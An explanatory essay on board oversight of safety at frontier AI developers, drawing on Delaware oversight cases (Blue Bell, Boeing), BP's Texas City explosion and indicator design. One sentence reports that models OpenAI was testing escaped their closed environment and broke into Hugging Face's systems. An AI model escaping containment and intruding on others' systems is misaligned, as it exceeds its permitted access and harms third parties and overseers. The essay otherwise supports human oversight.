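# What Safety Information the Boards of Frontier AI Developers Should Receive

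## What a board does and why safety information is hard for it to get

A board of directors is a small group that appoints a company's chief executive, oversees the company, and can dismiss the chief executive. Management, meaning the chief executive and the officers and teams below, runs the company day to day. Frontier AI developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability of the day, have the same split. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google's parent Alphabet, Meta and xAI. All five have published policies on models that could help someone make a biological weapon or carry out a major cyberattack, so their directors have to watch for risks more serious than poor sales. But directors do not sit in on model testing or read the engineers' logs, so nearly everything they know about safety comes from the managers they oversee.

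### The board's work and management's work

A board chooses the chief executive and sets their pay, approves the budget and any large acquisition, and decides how much risk the company may take. It leaves other decisions to management. At an AI developer, the board therefore decides on the safety framework (the published policy on which model capabilities call for which safeguards), while management decides which tests to run in a given week.

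It is less clear whether the board or management should decide on model releases. Companies don't normally ask their directors before they ship a product, but releasing a model that might help someone attack a power grid looks more like a board decision about how much risk to take. OpenAI has given part of that decision to a committee of its nonprofit parent's board, which can halt a release under commitments set out in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

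Directors do most of their detailed work in committees, where a few of them study one subject closely and report back to the full board. The usual subjects are the accounts, executive pay and the nomination of new directors. Anthropic also has a safety and risk committee. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, its members in October 2026 were Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official.

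An independent director is not an employee and has no tie to the company that could compromise their judgement. A board needs members who can vote the chief executive out, which the chief executive's subordinates are unlikely to do, so stock exchanges require most listed companies to have a majority of independent directors. They exempt a "controlled company", in which one person or group holds more than half the votes for directors. investingLive (2026) reported from SpaceX's listing documents that the rocket company, which now owns xAI, planned to claim that exemption. KSL reported that Anthropic has used its own exemption to seat its president Daniela Amodei, the chief executive's sister, on the committee that nominates directors.

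People can also disagree about who counts as independent. In July 2026 OpenAI added the heads of two banks to its board, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY (Dina, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, 2026). Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical of OpenAI's restructuring, objected that both banks are OpenAI customers, prominent enough for OpenAI to profile them on its website. This is a possible conflict of interest, but it doesn't show that either man would be lenient with management.

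### Why the facts thin out on the way up

The most independent members of a board usually know the least about the company. An outside director typically has another job, attends a handful of meetings a year and prepares for them by reading papers that management wrote.

Suppose an engineer at an AI developer finds that a monitoring tool has been missing one kind of behaviour for six weeks. Her team leader lists it among nine items in a weekly note. The head of safety writes to the executives that monitoring is improving and some gaps remain. The board paper marks monitoring with a green square. Nobody lied, and each person summarised reasonably what they had been told. But they were summarising a problem that reflected on their own work, and a director who sees the green square has no particular reason to ask about it.

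Bad faith makes this worse, but the problem can occur without it, because the chief executive may not know about the six weeks either.

Boards have a few ways to get information that management has not filtered. Internal audit is a team, independent of the operating managers, that tests whether controls work and reports to the board. External evaluators test a developer's models or its safety controls. An escalation rule fixes in advance which events people must report, to whom and how fast, so that managers don't have to decide whether news is bad enough to report. A board can also hire its own staff. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that OpenAI's nonprofit had anyone dedicated to overseeing the company, though such staff could exist without any public record.

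Directors also have a legal reason to care about this, because Delaware law, which governs many large American companies, requires them to set up a reporting system for central risks and to respond to warnings.

### Accountability indicators and management metrics

A board needs a different kind of figure from those engineers use. If it asked for every test result, it could receive more information than it can absorb.

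An accountability indicator is a stable, checkable figure that a board uses to judge whether management has kept risk within agreed limits. Management metrics are detailed, frequently revised figures that teams use to find and fix problems. For example, if a town pays a company to run its buses, the councillors might ask for one accountability indicator each quarter, the number of buses that went out with an overdue brake inspection, with an agreed limit of zero. The mechanics at the depot use management metrics, such as the wear on each brake pad, and change what they measure whenever they discover a new way for brakes to fail.

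The councillors would learn very little from four hundred brake pad readings. If the depot manager's bonus depended on pad wear, the mechanics would also have a reason to measure the buses in good condition first.

The overdue inspections are also a leading indicator, because they show the state of a safeguard before anyone gets hurt. A crash count is a lagging indicator, which measures harm or failures that have already happened. A board that sees only crash counts learns about faulty brakes too late to prevent a crash, and a long run without one may only be luck.

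### The safety data a developer has

A frontier AI developer produces at least six kinds of safety data.

- Capability evaluations test what a model can do, above all what dangerous things it can do. The developer compares the results with its capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous capability that trigger stronger safeguards.
- Safeguard tests check whether the protections hold. Testers play the attacker and try to get help from the model that it should refuse, or to slip past the filters around it.
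- Monitoring of AI agents inside the company covers models that carry out long tasks on their own, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. It shows what the agents did and how much of their activity anyone, or any automated monitor, checked.
- Security findings concern theft and intrusion: whether an outsider or a rogue employee could copy a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, or get into the systems that train it.
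- Incident records describe what went wrong or nearly did, with causes and repairs.
- Staff concerns are what employees tell a manager, a confidential hotline or a director. Sometimes they are the only sign of a problem for which nobody has yet built a test.

Safety frameworks already call for much of this work. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, compared the frameworks of twelve companies. Nine set capability thresholds, eleven included measures to protect model weights, and all twelve included some intention to have internal or external oversight. But a company can intend to have oversight without setting a rule about what its board sees.

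Most of these six kinds can supply both sorts of figure. In agent monitoring, for example, the share of agent activity that the monitors covered would be a decent accountability indicator, while the daily queue of alerts belongs with the team that clears it. Staff concerns fit least well. A board can count them, but a low count may mean that all is well or that people are afraid to speak, and a director would have to read some of the concerns to tell which.

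### Who chooses the directors

Whoever elects the directors also decides, indirectly, who will be asking for all this. The table gives the position in early December 2026.

| Developer | Ownership | Who elects the directors |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Private company; a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls it and owns part of it | The Foundation appoints all of them and can replace them at any time |
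| Anthropic | Listed on Nasdaq since November 2026 | An independent trust elects a majority; the seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the votes on the rest |
| Alphabet (Google DeepMind) | Listed on Nasdaq | Shareholders, but founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold most of the votes |
| Meta | Listed on Nasdaq | Shareholders, but founder Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the votes |
| xAI | Part of SpaceX, which listed in 2026 | Elon Musk's votes can elect the whole SpaceX board |

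The Foundation's control of OpenAI comes from special voting rights, not the size of its stake. In October 2025, the Foundation held 26% of the company, Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees and other investors held 47%, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Those percentages have probably changed since, because OpenAI raised another $11 billion in November 2026, according to a source cited in CNA's *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says*. The Standard's *OpenAI, ready to IPO in 2027, now counts majority of sales* (2026) reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, expected the company to be ready for a stock-market listing in 2027.

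Mascarenhas and Lipschultz, in *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion, surpassing SpaceX's record debut*, described Anthropic's listing as the first by a frontier AI lab, which is true if labs inside larger companies are excluded. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the registration document for the sale, explains the company's voting arrangements. The trustees are to have no financial interest in the company, and the co-founders' 50.1% of the vote comes from a single special share with no economic value.

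xAI no longer has a separate place in the picture. It merged into SpaceX before SpaceX went public, as Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026) reported, so the board that matters is SpaceX's. Musk held 85.1% of the votes at the time of the filing. In SpaceX's *S-1/A*, an amended version of that filing, the company told investors that his Class B shares, which carry ten votes each, let him elect a majority of the board and that his votes could decide the remaining seats too.

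Ordinary outside shareholders cannot choose the board at any of the five companies, so they cannot threaten to vote out inattentive directors, as they can at most listed companies. At OpenAI and Anthropic, a body formally separate from management picks all or most of the directors, though nearly the same people sit on the boards of OpenAI's nonprofit and its company. At SpaceX, Musk is chief executive and chairman, and only a vote of the Class B shares can remove him from either post, according to Fortune (2026). investingLive put his share of that class at 93.6%. A SpaceX director who read an alarming safety report could argue with Musk, resign or go to a regulator, but the board could not dismiss Musk against his will.

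### What sets these companies apart

Frontier AI developers differ from most companies in three ways. The possible harm falls largely on outsiders, the risk can arise before there is any product to sell, and the methods for measuring it are immature. Chemical plants and virus laboratories share some of these features, but the combination is unusual, and each feature changes what a board needs to know.

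A developer's financial reports may not reveal the harm its models do to outsiders. When a restaurant chain poisons its customers, sales fall and lawsuits arrive, so even a board that reads only financial reports will find out eventually. If a model helps someone attack a hospital's computers, the developer's revenue may not change at all. The law partly addresses this problem through the public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company both take this form. OpenAI is also under a stricter rule, because the Delaware Department of Justice obtained a commitment that its directors will consider only the mission, and not the shareholders' money, on safety and security questions. But being a public benefit corporation gives outsiders no vote and no means of complaint. Anthropic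 acknowledged in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the form does not by itself make directors accountable to the people the company affects, and it does not give directors any information about those people either.

A board that hears about safety only when a launch is due, which is when software companies naturally tend to ask about it, will miss the risks that arise during development. A thief can steal a model's weights months before release, and an agent can do damage while its developer is still testing it. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in testing had escaped their closed environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models. The frameworks partly allow for this. Eight of the twelve that METR compared had conditions for halting a model's development, and OpenAI's requires safeguards during development for any model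 that reaches the framework's highest capability level, whether or not the company plans to release it.

Immature measurement is, I think, the hardest of the three to fix by good governance, because better reporting lines can't give a board knowledge that nobody has. Among the thresholds that METR collected in December 2025, Anthropic's was whether a model could "significantly help" people with basic technical training to make and use weapons of mass destruction, and OpenAI's was whether it could give "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices. A director can't check "significantly" the way an auditor checks a bank balance. The results also depend on how hard the testers tried, since a model that fails a dangerous task may pass it with better tools or instructions. Only seven of the twelve frameworks committed to drawing out a model's full ability.

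Companies differ in how much they rely on numerical risk thresholds. Microsoft defended the qualitative thresholds in its framework because they leave room for judgement while understanding of the risks is "nascent and evolving". xAI and Magic, a smaller developer of coding models, relied far more on numerical benchmarks. A board can more easily hold management to a number, but a model can stay under a fixed score and still be dangerous in a way the benchmark doesn't measure.

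Accountability indicators need to stay stable over time, which is difficult when safety tests go out of date as models improve. But some useful figures don't depend on advances in testing. A board can already have someone track whether the developer finished its tests before release, how much agent activity went unmonitored, and how many days passed between an incident and the first report of it.

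## Blue Bell and Boeing: what courts expect an ordinary board to be told

Delaware judges developed the duty of oversight in lawsuits over companies where something had already gone badly wrong. In one, shareholders sued the directors of Caremark, a health-care company that had paid about $250 million over charges that it rewarded doctors for sending it patients. Chancellor William Allen of the Delaware Court of Chancery, the state's business court, thought the claim weak and approved a modest settlement in 1996. But he also wrote that directors must make a good-faith effort to ensure that the company has a reporting system that can bring them the right information in time.

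The Delaware Supreme Court adopted Allen's rule in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), a case about a bank that had paid $50 million because its staff failed to comply with a federal law against money laundering. Directors can breach the duty by failing to set up any reporting system, or by having one and consciously ignoring its warnings.

Either way, the shareholders have to show bad faith. In the Blue Bell case, *Marchand v. Barnhill*, Delaware's then chief justice, Strine (2019), wrote that a board must "try". Delaware lets companies excuse directors from damages for carelessness but not for disloyalty, and its courts treat a board that didn't try as disloyal.

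Shareholders bring these lawsuits on the company's behalf, so any damages go to the company and not to the people it hurt. The Blue Bell and Boeing judgments both came at an early stage, when a judge takes the shareholders' factual allegations as true and decides only whether the case can continue. The shareholders based those allegations largely on company records but never had to prove them at trial.

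### Blue Bell's ice cream

Blue Bell, a Texas company, makes almost nothing but ice cream. In 2015 its products gave eight adults listeria, a bacterial infection, and three of them died. The company recalled everything it had sold, shut all its plants and laid off more than a third of its staff.

Blue Bell's managers had years of warning. In 2009 federal inspectors at the Texas plant saw condensation dripping into empty ice cream cartons. They came back in 2010 and found another drip, along with a spider and its web near the ingredients. The company had five positive tests for listeria in 2013 and ten in 2014.

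Almost none of this reached the directors. In January 2014 an outside laboratory twice reported signs of listeria at the Oklahoma plant, and the board met a few days later without discussing the results. In April the minutes recorded a brief discussion of plant operations and a good report from a state environmental agency. In September the head of operations mentioned that an outside sanitation audit had gone well. The board first discussed listeria in late February 2015, two days after the company started recalling products, and then left the response to management.

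Strine listed six gaps in what the board had done:

- It had no committee that dealt with food safety.
- It had no rule or routine that obliged management to keep it informed about food safety.
- It had no schedule, such as once a quarter, for considering the main food-safety risks.
- Managers received warnings in the period before the deaths, and the minutes contained no evidence that they passed them on.
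- Managers gave the board some good news about food safety, but not the important reports that contradicted it.
- The minutes showed no regular discussion of food safety.

A board could create the committee, the rule and the schedule at a single meeting, and at almost no cost.

In their defence, the directors argued that Blue Bell had a sanitation manual, paid for outside audits and underwent government inspections, and that managers regularly briefed the board on operations. The lower court accepted this and dismissed the case, reasoning that the shareholder's real complaint was that the controls had worked badly. Strine reversed. He wrote that the manuals and inspections showed that managers were following some of the rules, but not that the board had any system of its own. The briefings were not enough either, because managers at any company touch on operations at every board meeting,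 and the duty would mean nothing if that satisfied it.

The board's later conduct suggests another reason it heard so little. In 2016 it voted to take the chairmanship away from Paul Kruse, the chief executive, whose family had run the company since 1919. After he threatened to resign, the directors voted to give it back.

### Boeing's 737 MAX

Boeing's directors received far more documents than Blue Bell's did. The company's new 737 MAX had large engines that tended to tip its nose up, so Boeing added software, called MCAS, to push the nose down. MCAS relied on a single sensor of a type known to fail. In October 2018, a Lion Air flight crashed off Indonesia after MCAS repeatedly forced the nose down, killing all 189 people on board. An Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in the same way in March 2019, killing 157.

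*In re Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (Zurn, 2021) let the shareholders' main claim go ahead in the Court of Chancery. The judge's account of the facts shows how far the directors' information differed from what others at Boeing knew.

| Period | What people inside Boeing knew | What the board heard |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first crash | An internal analysis found that an MCAS failure could be catastrophic if a pilot took more than ten seconds to respond | Reports on the plane's cost, production and progress towards certification |
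| From August 2017 | A warning light for faulty sensor readings did not work on most of the planes | Apparently nothing |
| Summer 2018 | A senior engineer at the factory told managers he was hesitant to put his family on a Boeing plane | None of the staff complaints about safety |
| November 2018, after the first crash | Boeing's own assessment agreed with the regulator's that the risk of catastrophic failure was unacceptably high | Assurances from the chief executive that the fleet was safe |

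Boeing's board had five committees, and none was responsible for overseeing aircraft safety. The audit committee handled risk but concentrated on financial risk and, according to the complaint, never mentioned safety in connection with the 737 MAX between the plane's development and its grounding. Staff could take safety concerns to the Safety Review Board, but mid-level managers ran it and it had no channel for reporting to the directors.

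The lawyers for Boeing's directors pointed to slides that called safety an "enduring value", to factory visits, and to regular updates on the regulator's review of the plane. But Zurn found that the board had followed the review because it affected delivery dates and revenue, and that no one had required management to report on safety. The chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, decided when to write to the directors and what to tell them.

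I think her explanation of why this matters is the most useful part of the judgment. A board delegates nearly everything, so it has to treat silence as a sign that things are going well. That is reasonable if managers must report certain problems, because silence then means there was probably nothing to report. If managers report only when they choose to, directors who hear nothing can't tell whether there is a problem.

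Muilenburg's choices after the first crash illustrate the problem. He first wrote to the board a week after the crash, in half a page that didn't mention MCAS. When *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Boeing had not told pilots about the system, he told the directors that the claim was "categorically false". The board's first call about the crash was optional, and no minutes of it exist. Management's notes for the call explained MCAS and a planned software fix, so the directors may have learned about both, but the notes also presented the plane as safe. In December the board spent five minutes on a legal memo that covered the crash among other matters. In February 2019 it decided to delay any investigation at least until the regulators had finished theirs, and the second plane crashed two weeks later.

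This conduct also fell under the other branch of the duty, ignoring a warning. Zurn noted that the directors had not needed an internal reporting system to learn of a plane crash. Newspapers had reported the crash and its suspected cause, and the records did not show the directors pressing Muilenburg about either.

After the second crash he added "safety metrics" to his monthly report, but these covered lost workdays, injuries and near misses among Boeing's own staff. Directors could learn nothing from them about whether the planes were safe to fly.

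Muilenburg may not have known everything himself. He did not start getting weekly reports of the safety issues that ordinary engineers were discussing until late 2019, and he eventually acknowledged that better information would have supported grounding the planes after the first crash. By then the board had set up a permanent safety committee and a way for staff complaints to reach it. But directors may take little part in a committee's work. An earlier, temporary committee held eighteen fact-finding sessions on aircraft safety, and at more than half of them only one director was present.

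Zurn dismissed the claims against Boeing's officers and a claim over the roughly $38.6 million in share awards that Muilenburg kept when he left. The directors settled the rest in November 2021 for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid to Boeing. Boeing also agreed to appoint an ombudsperson for staff concerns and to add a director with experience in aviation, engineering or product safety. The directors admitted no wrongdoing, and no court decided whether they had acted in bad faith.

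### What directors can demand, and what they may trust

Directors can seek out information themselves instead of waiting for management to send it. Section 220 of Delaware's General Corporation Law lets any director examine the company's books and records for a purpose reasonably related to the director's role. If the company refuses, the director can go to the Court of Chancery, where the company has to prove that the purpose is improper.

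This is a strong right, but directors have to know what to look for. In the earlier example of the faulty monitoring tool, a director could have found the gap in the team's weekly notes, but the green square gave her no reason to ask for them. She also can't inspect the results of a test that nobody ran, or a worry that an engineer never wrote down.

A determined chief executive can also make it very hard for directors to ask ordinary questions. The law firm Goodwin (2026) described how Arthur Demoulas, who ran the supermarket chain Market Basket, refused to give directors his mobile number, claimed not to use email or text, and limited contact almost entirely to formal meetings. In August 2024 the independent directors gave him a list of concerns that included budgets and access to his managers, and he resisted. The dispute went to trial in the Delaware Court of Chancery, which confirmed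 in *DSM HoldCo, Inc. v. Demoulas* (2026) that the board had the authority to remove him. That power made the directors' requests hard to ignore in the end, and SpaceX's board lacks it over Elon Musk.

Section 141(e) of the same law also fully protects directors who rely in good faith on company records, or on reports from officers, employees and board committees. It covers reliance on outside experts too, if the company chose the expert with reasonable care and the director reasonably believes the subject is within the expert's competence. Few sensible people would join a board without this protection, because no part-time director can check everything.

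But directors must rely on a report in good faith, which is difficult once they have seen evidence that it is wrong. Boeing's directors accepted Muilenburg's assurances after press coverage gave them a specific reason for doubt. A director of an AI developer could normally trust the head of safety's statement that a model had passed its tests. If she had also read an external evaluator's report that the testers ran out of time, a court would expect her at least to ask about it.

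### The fear of a written record

A cautious company lawyer might suggest warning the board by phone rather than in writing. If the head of safety at an AI developer sends the directors a paper saying that a new model's safeguards are weak, and someone later uses the model to cause harm, the paper becomes evidence that the directors knew about the weakness.

The Boeing case gives this worry some support. Five days after the second crash, a director, Arthur Collins, proposed devoting a whole board meeting to quality and recalled that at another company he had opened every meeting with product safety. Zurn cited his emails as evidence that the directors had known what they should have been doing.

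Even so, the shareholders built most of their case on what the records lacked. They obtained more than 44,100 documents from Boeing, totalling over 630,000 pages, and Zurn held it reasonable to infer that any evidence in the directors' favour missing from those documents did not exist. The law firm Weil (2021) observed that the case depended on what the directors had failed to do, "or at least did not document doing". In the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Weil Gotshal Discusses Boeing Decision and Board Oversight of Product Safety Risks* (2021), the firm advised boards to record their safety oversight in a form they can give to shareholders who ask for it. Strine had also drawn his conclusions about Blue Bell largely from what its minutes left out.

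Delaware has since amended its law, in March 2025, to generally limit the records shareholders can obtain to formal ones, such as minutes and materials given to the board. This makes a frank board paper easier for a plaintiff to find than other company records, but it also leaves a board whose papers never discuss safety with little to show in its defence.

So the phone call is poor protection against an oversight claim. It may work better against other lawsuits, such as one by a victim who has to prove that the company knew of a danger, and a lawyer can reasonably worry about those. The worst record for a director is probably a clear written warning with no sign that anyone responded to it. A board can avoid that by responding to the warning and recording its decision in the minutes.

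### How far the duty reaches at an AI developer

An AI developer could do most of what Strine and Zurn asked for without telling its board much. OpenAI and Anthropic both have board-level safety committees, which Blue Bell and Boeing lacked. If such a committee meets regularly and management has to report to it, a shareholder would struggle to argue that the directors had made no effort, even if the reports were vague or measured the wrong things.

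Plaintiffs usually lose for this reason. Strine cited a case against the directors of General Motors, brought after customers had died. The court dismissed it because the company had a system for reporting risk to the board and the shareholders complained only that the system should have been better. A claim against Citigroup's directors over billions of dollars in losses on subprime mortgages failed because the bank had procedures for monitoring risk. In another case, managers had deliberately hidden wrongdoing from the audit committee, and the court dismissed the claim against the directors.

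Successful claims have become somewhat less rare since Blue Bell. According to Sidley's *Delaware Chancery Court Affirms Importance of Director Oversight*, courts applied the ruling to a drug company and an auto-parts company before Boeing. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Boeing* (2021) described Boeing as one of a series of product-safety cases in which independent directors faced possible personal liability. But these rulings concern whether a board tried to stay informed. Allen had left the level of detail to the directors' business judgement, so the duty doesn't specify whether a board needs to see information such as the results of safeguard tests or the share of agent activity that went unmonitored.

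It is also unclear whether the duty covers dangers that a company creates without breaking any law. Food and aircraft are heavily regulated, and Strine wrote of a company's "central compliance risks". A developer might break no law by releasing a model that helps a stranger attack a hospital's computers. But Strine also said that directors must monitor a company's "operational viability", and Zurn stressed the safety of products that consumers widely use. Neither judge accepted that following the regulations was enough. A court could apply that reasoning to an AI model, but this would extend the duty significantly. New laws that require developers to manage and report certain risks will make that extension less necessary, because ignoring those risks would then be an ordinary compliance failure.

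The harder obstacle is that the claim belongs to the company, so shareholders who sue on its behalf can recover only the company's losses. Boeing's shareholders could sue because the crashes had cost Boeing billions of dollars. If a model harms outsiders but the developer loses nothing, shareholders may have no loss to recover, however little the directors knew.

A public benefit corporation changes this only in part. Its directors can't excuse ignorance of a danger by saying they were concerned only with profit, and OpenAI's directors have even less room for that defence because they must consider only the mission when making safety decisions. Delaware law also protects a director's decision on how to balance profit against the public purpose only if the decision was informed, which gives these boards another reason to want safety information. But only shareholders can sue over that balance,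 and they must hold at least 2% of the shares or, at a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less.

These rules don't govern all five developers. xAI's parent, SpaceX, moved its incorporation from Delaware to Texas in 2024, so it answers to Texas courts, which can choose whether to follow the Delaware judgments.

No Delaware court appears to have ruled yet on whether an AI developer's directors breached their oversight duty by failing to inform themselves about a model's dangers. The closest case involved Meta, whose directors went on trial in Delaware in July 2025 over their oversight of Facebook users' privacy and settled on the second day. That claim also depended on a legal obligation, because shareholders alleged the directors had let the company violate a 2012 privacy agreement with the Federal Trade Commission.

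## The Texas City refinery explosion: separating the board's indicators from the managers'

BP, a British oil company, had a better-developed system for reporting safety to its directors than Blue Bell or Boeing did. A board committee monitored safety, and management sent it a report every year. Delaware's judges had no authority over BP, but its directors could have shown that they had most of what those judges later found missing at other companies. On 23 March 2005, BP's refinery at Texas City, near Houston, exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180.

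### What BP measured

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's report *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) describes an accident that happened while workers were restarting a unit after a month of maintenance. For more than three hours they pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot tower while the valve that should have drained it stayed shut. The tower's level gauge covered only the bottom nine feet. Shortly after 1 p.m., the control room screen showed a level of 7.9 feet when the liquid was actually at 158 feet. The liquid overflowed into an old drum with a stack open to the air, shot out of the stack and formed a vapour cloud, which an idling truck probably ignited. Everyone killed was a contractor working in or near trailers that BP had put as close as 121 feet from the drum.

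BP's executives had a similar problem with the refinery as a whole, because their main safety figure covered only a small part of the danger. Refiners distinguish personal safety, which concerns slips, falls and vehicle accidents, from process safety, which concerns leaks, fires and explosions. A fall usually hurts one worker, while an explosion can kill many people, including neighbours. BP mostly measured and rewarded personal safety.

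BP relied on the injury rate, which is the number of recorded injuries and illnesses per 100 full-time workers each year. It counted a death in this rate the same as an injury. At a refinery with about 1,800 employees, two deaths would have raised the rate by about 0.1.

In July 2004 the refinery's managers told the head of BP's refining and marketing business that the site had achieved its "best ever" injury rate. That March a pipe had burst and started a fire that caused $30 million in damage, and in May a contractor had died in a fall. In September hot water and steam killed two more workers.

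The refinery also had figures that showed the plant getting worse. Material escaped from pipes, tanks and other equipment 399 times in 2002 and 607 times in 2004. The site's process safety staff tracked the share of fixes due, such as repairs and new procedures, that managers had completed. That share fell from 95% in 2002 to 79% in 2004, against a target of 90%. For fixes that came out of incident investigations, it was only 33% at the end of 2004.

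None of this affected anyone's bonus. The refinery's bonus plan gave cost a weight of 50% and safety 10%, and in 2003 and 2004 its only safety measure was the injury rate. On 15 March 2005 the site's safety plan warned that the refinery would probably "kill someone in the next 12-18 months". On 17 March, six days before the explosion, the refinery's manager told his supervisors that safety performance so far that year "may be the best ever", and thanked them for efforts that had led an executive to raise everyone's bonus.

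The injury rate may well have been accurate. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), known as the Baker Panel, found that personal safety at BP had improved considerably. BP mistakenly treated this improvement as evidence about the risk of explosions. According to one of its vice-presidents, executives had considered intervening at Texas City but decided against it because injury rates were improving. British regulators had already told BP, after accidents at its Grangemouth refinery in Scotland in 2000, that it needed separate indicators for process safety.

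### What reached BP's board

BP's rules required the head of each refinery to send an annual safety report to the group's chief executive. In practice, the reports went to the refining vice-president's staff, who merged them. More senior managers merged the results again for the chief executive, and the staff also prepared a group-wide version for the board's committee.

The Baker Panel found that by the time the figures reached the head office of the refining and marketing business, they no longer showed how each refinery was doing. In August 2004 the Texas City process safety manager calculated that his refinery accounted for more than 90% of the year's process safety losses across all BP's refining, or $136 million. A director who saw only the total could not have known that nearly all of it came from one refinery.

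The merged reports also left out events that a director would have wanted to know about. The refining and marketing report to the chief executive for 2004 described "real advancements" in safety but did not mention the three major accidents and three deaths at Texas City that year. The reports to the board also omitted the accidents.

Even so, the directors received some information about process safety. Management's annual reports to the committee from 1999 to 2005 covered the condition of BP's plants, identified risks and described plans to deal with them. But BP had no effective way to tell whether those plans were working, and the Baker Panel described a "substantial gulf" between how BP's safety systems performed and how the company thought they performed. Directors could therefore have read about a sensible plan every year while the plant's condition got worse.

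The U.S. Chemical Safety Board listed the directors' ineffective oversight among the root causes of the explosion. The Baker Panel wrote only that the directors had not ensured, "as a best practice", that management ran an effective process safety system. The panel's charter barred it from assigning blame, so its milder wording doesn't mean the directors were blameless.

Some bad news did get out of Texas City. In February 2005 two BP vice-presidents visited Houston and heard about the previous year's deaths, the unfinished safety fixes and the staff's fear of a disaster. But BP's refining executives had recently asked the refinery to cut its budget by a quarter, and had restored less than half of the cut after its manager objected. They therefore had an obvious reason not to tell the board that the refinery was too dangerous for budget cuts.

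### The four tiers

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board asked the American Petroleum Institute (the oil industry's trade association) and the United Steelworkers union to develop a standard set of process safety indicators, some for nationwide public reporting and others for use at individual sites. The institute published the indicators in 2010 as Recommended Practice 754. It has four tiers, with serious accidents at the top and the routine upkeep of safeguards at the bottom.

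- Tier 1 counts the most serious releases of material, such as those that kill someone, injure a worker badly enough to miss work, cause a costly fire or force neighbours to take shelter. The 2005 explosion would count, and so would the fire from the burst pipe a year earlier.
- Tier 2 counts less serious releases. A leak that burns a worker who needs medical treatment but doesn't miss a day of work would go here.
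- Tier 3 counts challenges to the safety systems, where something went wrong but stopped short of a Tier 1 or Tier 2 event. For example, operators might fill a tower past its safe limit and bring the level down before anything escaped.
- Tier 4 measures whether people are doing the work that keeps the safeguards in order. The completion rate for safety fixes at Texas City is a Tier 4 figure.

The top two tiers suit comparison and public reporting because every company uses the same definitions and serious accidents are hard to hide. The standard also converts the counts into rates per hour worked, so a large refinery doesn't look worse than a small one just because more people work there.

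Tier 3 figures are poorly suited to comparing refineries. Each site sets its own operating limits, so a refinery with cautious limits will record more breaches than a careless one with the same equipment. Tier 4 figures are also hard to compare, since one refinery may schedule twice as many inspections as another and finish a smaller share of them. But a site's managers know what a breach of their own limit means and can respond the same day.

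A board can't rely on the top tiers alone, because serious accidents are too rare at any one site. Suppose one refinery has a Tier 1 event every two years on average and another has one every year. If the events occur at random, the safer refinery has about a 61% chance of having none in a given year, and the more dangerous one has about a 37% chance. Directors can therefore learn little from one clean year about which kind of refinery they oversee. Pooling figures over many sites or several years gives them more information, but only after some of the accidents have happened.

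Directors can see figures that the public can't, so the standard's division between public and site figures doesn't quite match the division between a board's figures and its managers'. The Baker Panel recommended that BP's board monitor leading as well as lagging indicators. For each site, a sensible board would ask for the Tier 1 and Tier 2 counts and a few Tier 4 figures, such as overdue inspections of critical equipment. An AI developer could sort its safety data in much the same way.

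It is hard to tell how many accidents the standard has prevented. The refinery at Toledo, Ohio, one of the five the Baker Panel examined, later had a fatal release and fire. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Investigation Digest* (2025) linked that accident to Texas City, but we can infer little from one accident about how many there would have been without the indicators.

### Measuring to improve and measuring to judge

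Health care had run into a similar problem. In *The Three Faces of Performance Measurement* (1997), Solberg, Mosser and McDonald distinguished between measurement for improvement, for accountability and for research, and warned that mixing them could be counterproductive.

A clinic that wants patients to get test results sooner might time the wait for twenty patients, change how it handles samples, and time twenty more. That is enough to see whether the change helped. An insurer deciding which of two clinics to pay for needs many more patients, the same definition of a delay at both clinics, and an adjustment in case one clinic has sicker patients. If the clinic's staff had to meet the insurer's standard every time they tried a change, they would try very few.

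The table applies the distinction to a company.

| | Management metric (improvement) | Accountability indicator |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Find a fault and see whether the repair worked | Judge whether managers kept risk within agreed limits |
| Audience | The people doing the work | Directors, regulators and sometimes the public |
| Stability | The team changes it whenever it learns something | The definition stays the same for years, and managers can't change it alone |
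| Precision | A rough figure will do if it comes quickly | Precise enough to compare fairly between sites and years |
| Effect of attaching consequences | Staff record less, and the team loses its own warnings | Managers work harder on whatever it counts, and need watching by someone independent |

The board's figures need to be defined more precisely than the engineers', even though engineers work with far more detail. An engineer who misreads a figure perhaps loses an afternoon looking in the wrong place. But if a chief executive's pay depends on a figure, its definition has to be clear enough to hold up when someone disputes it.

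Solberg, Mosser and McDonald also thought that improvement data needed to be kept highly confidential, while the purpose of accountability data was exposure. If a board has every team's working figures sent straight to it, perhaps to be thorough, the teams will soon treat those figures as a judgment of their performance.

### What happens to a figure used to judge people

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical patterns in monetary policy tended to break down once the authorities tried to use them for control. Goodhart's law has since come to mean that a measure becomes less reliable when someone turns it into a target.

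Suppose two refineries each had 100 leaks last year, and workers at each reported 60. The company now offers managers a bonus if reported leaks fall. At refinery A, supervisors discourage reports. Leaks rise to 120, but workers report only 42. At refinery B, the manager replaces old pipes and encourages workers to report leaks. Leaks fall to 80, and workers report 72 of them.

Reported leaks have fallen by 30% at A and risen by 20% at B, so A's managers get the bonus. But they don't know about 78 of their leaks, compared with 8 at B, so they can't repair them. This can happen without anyone at A falsifying anything. A supervisor can decide that a leak was only a drip, or tell a tired worker that the form can wait.

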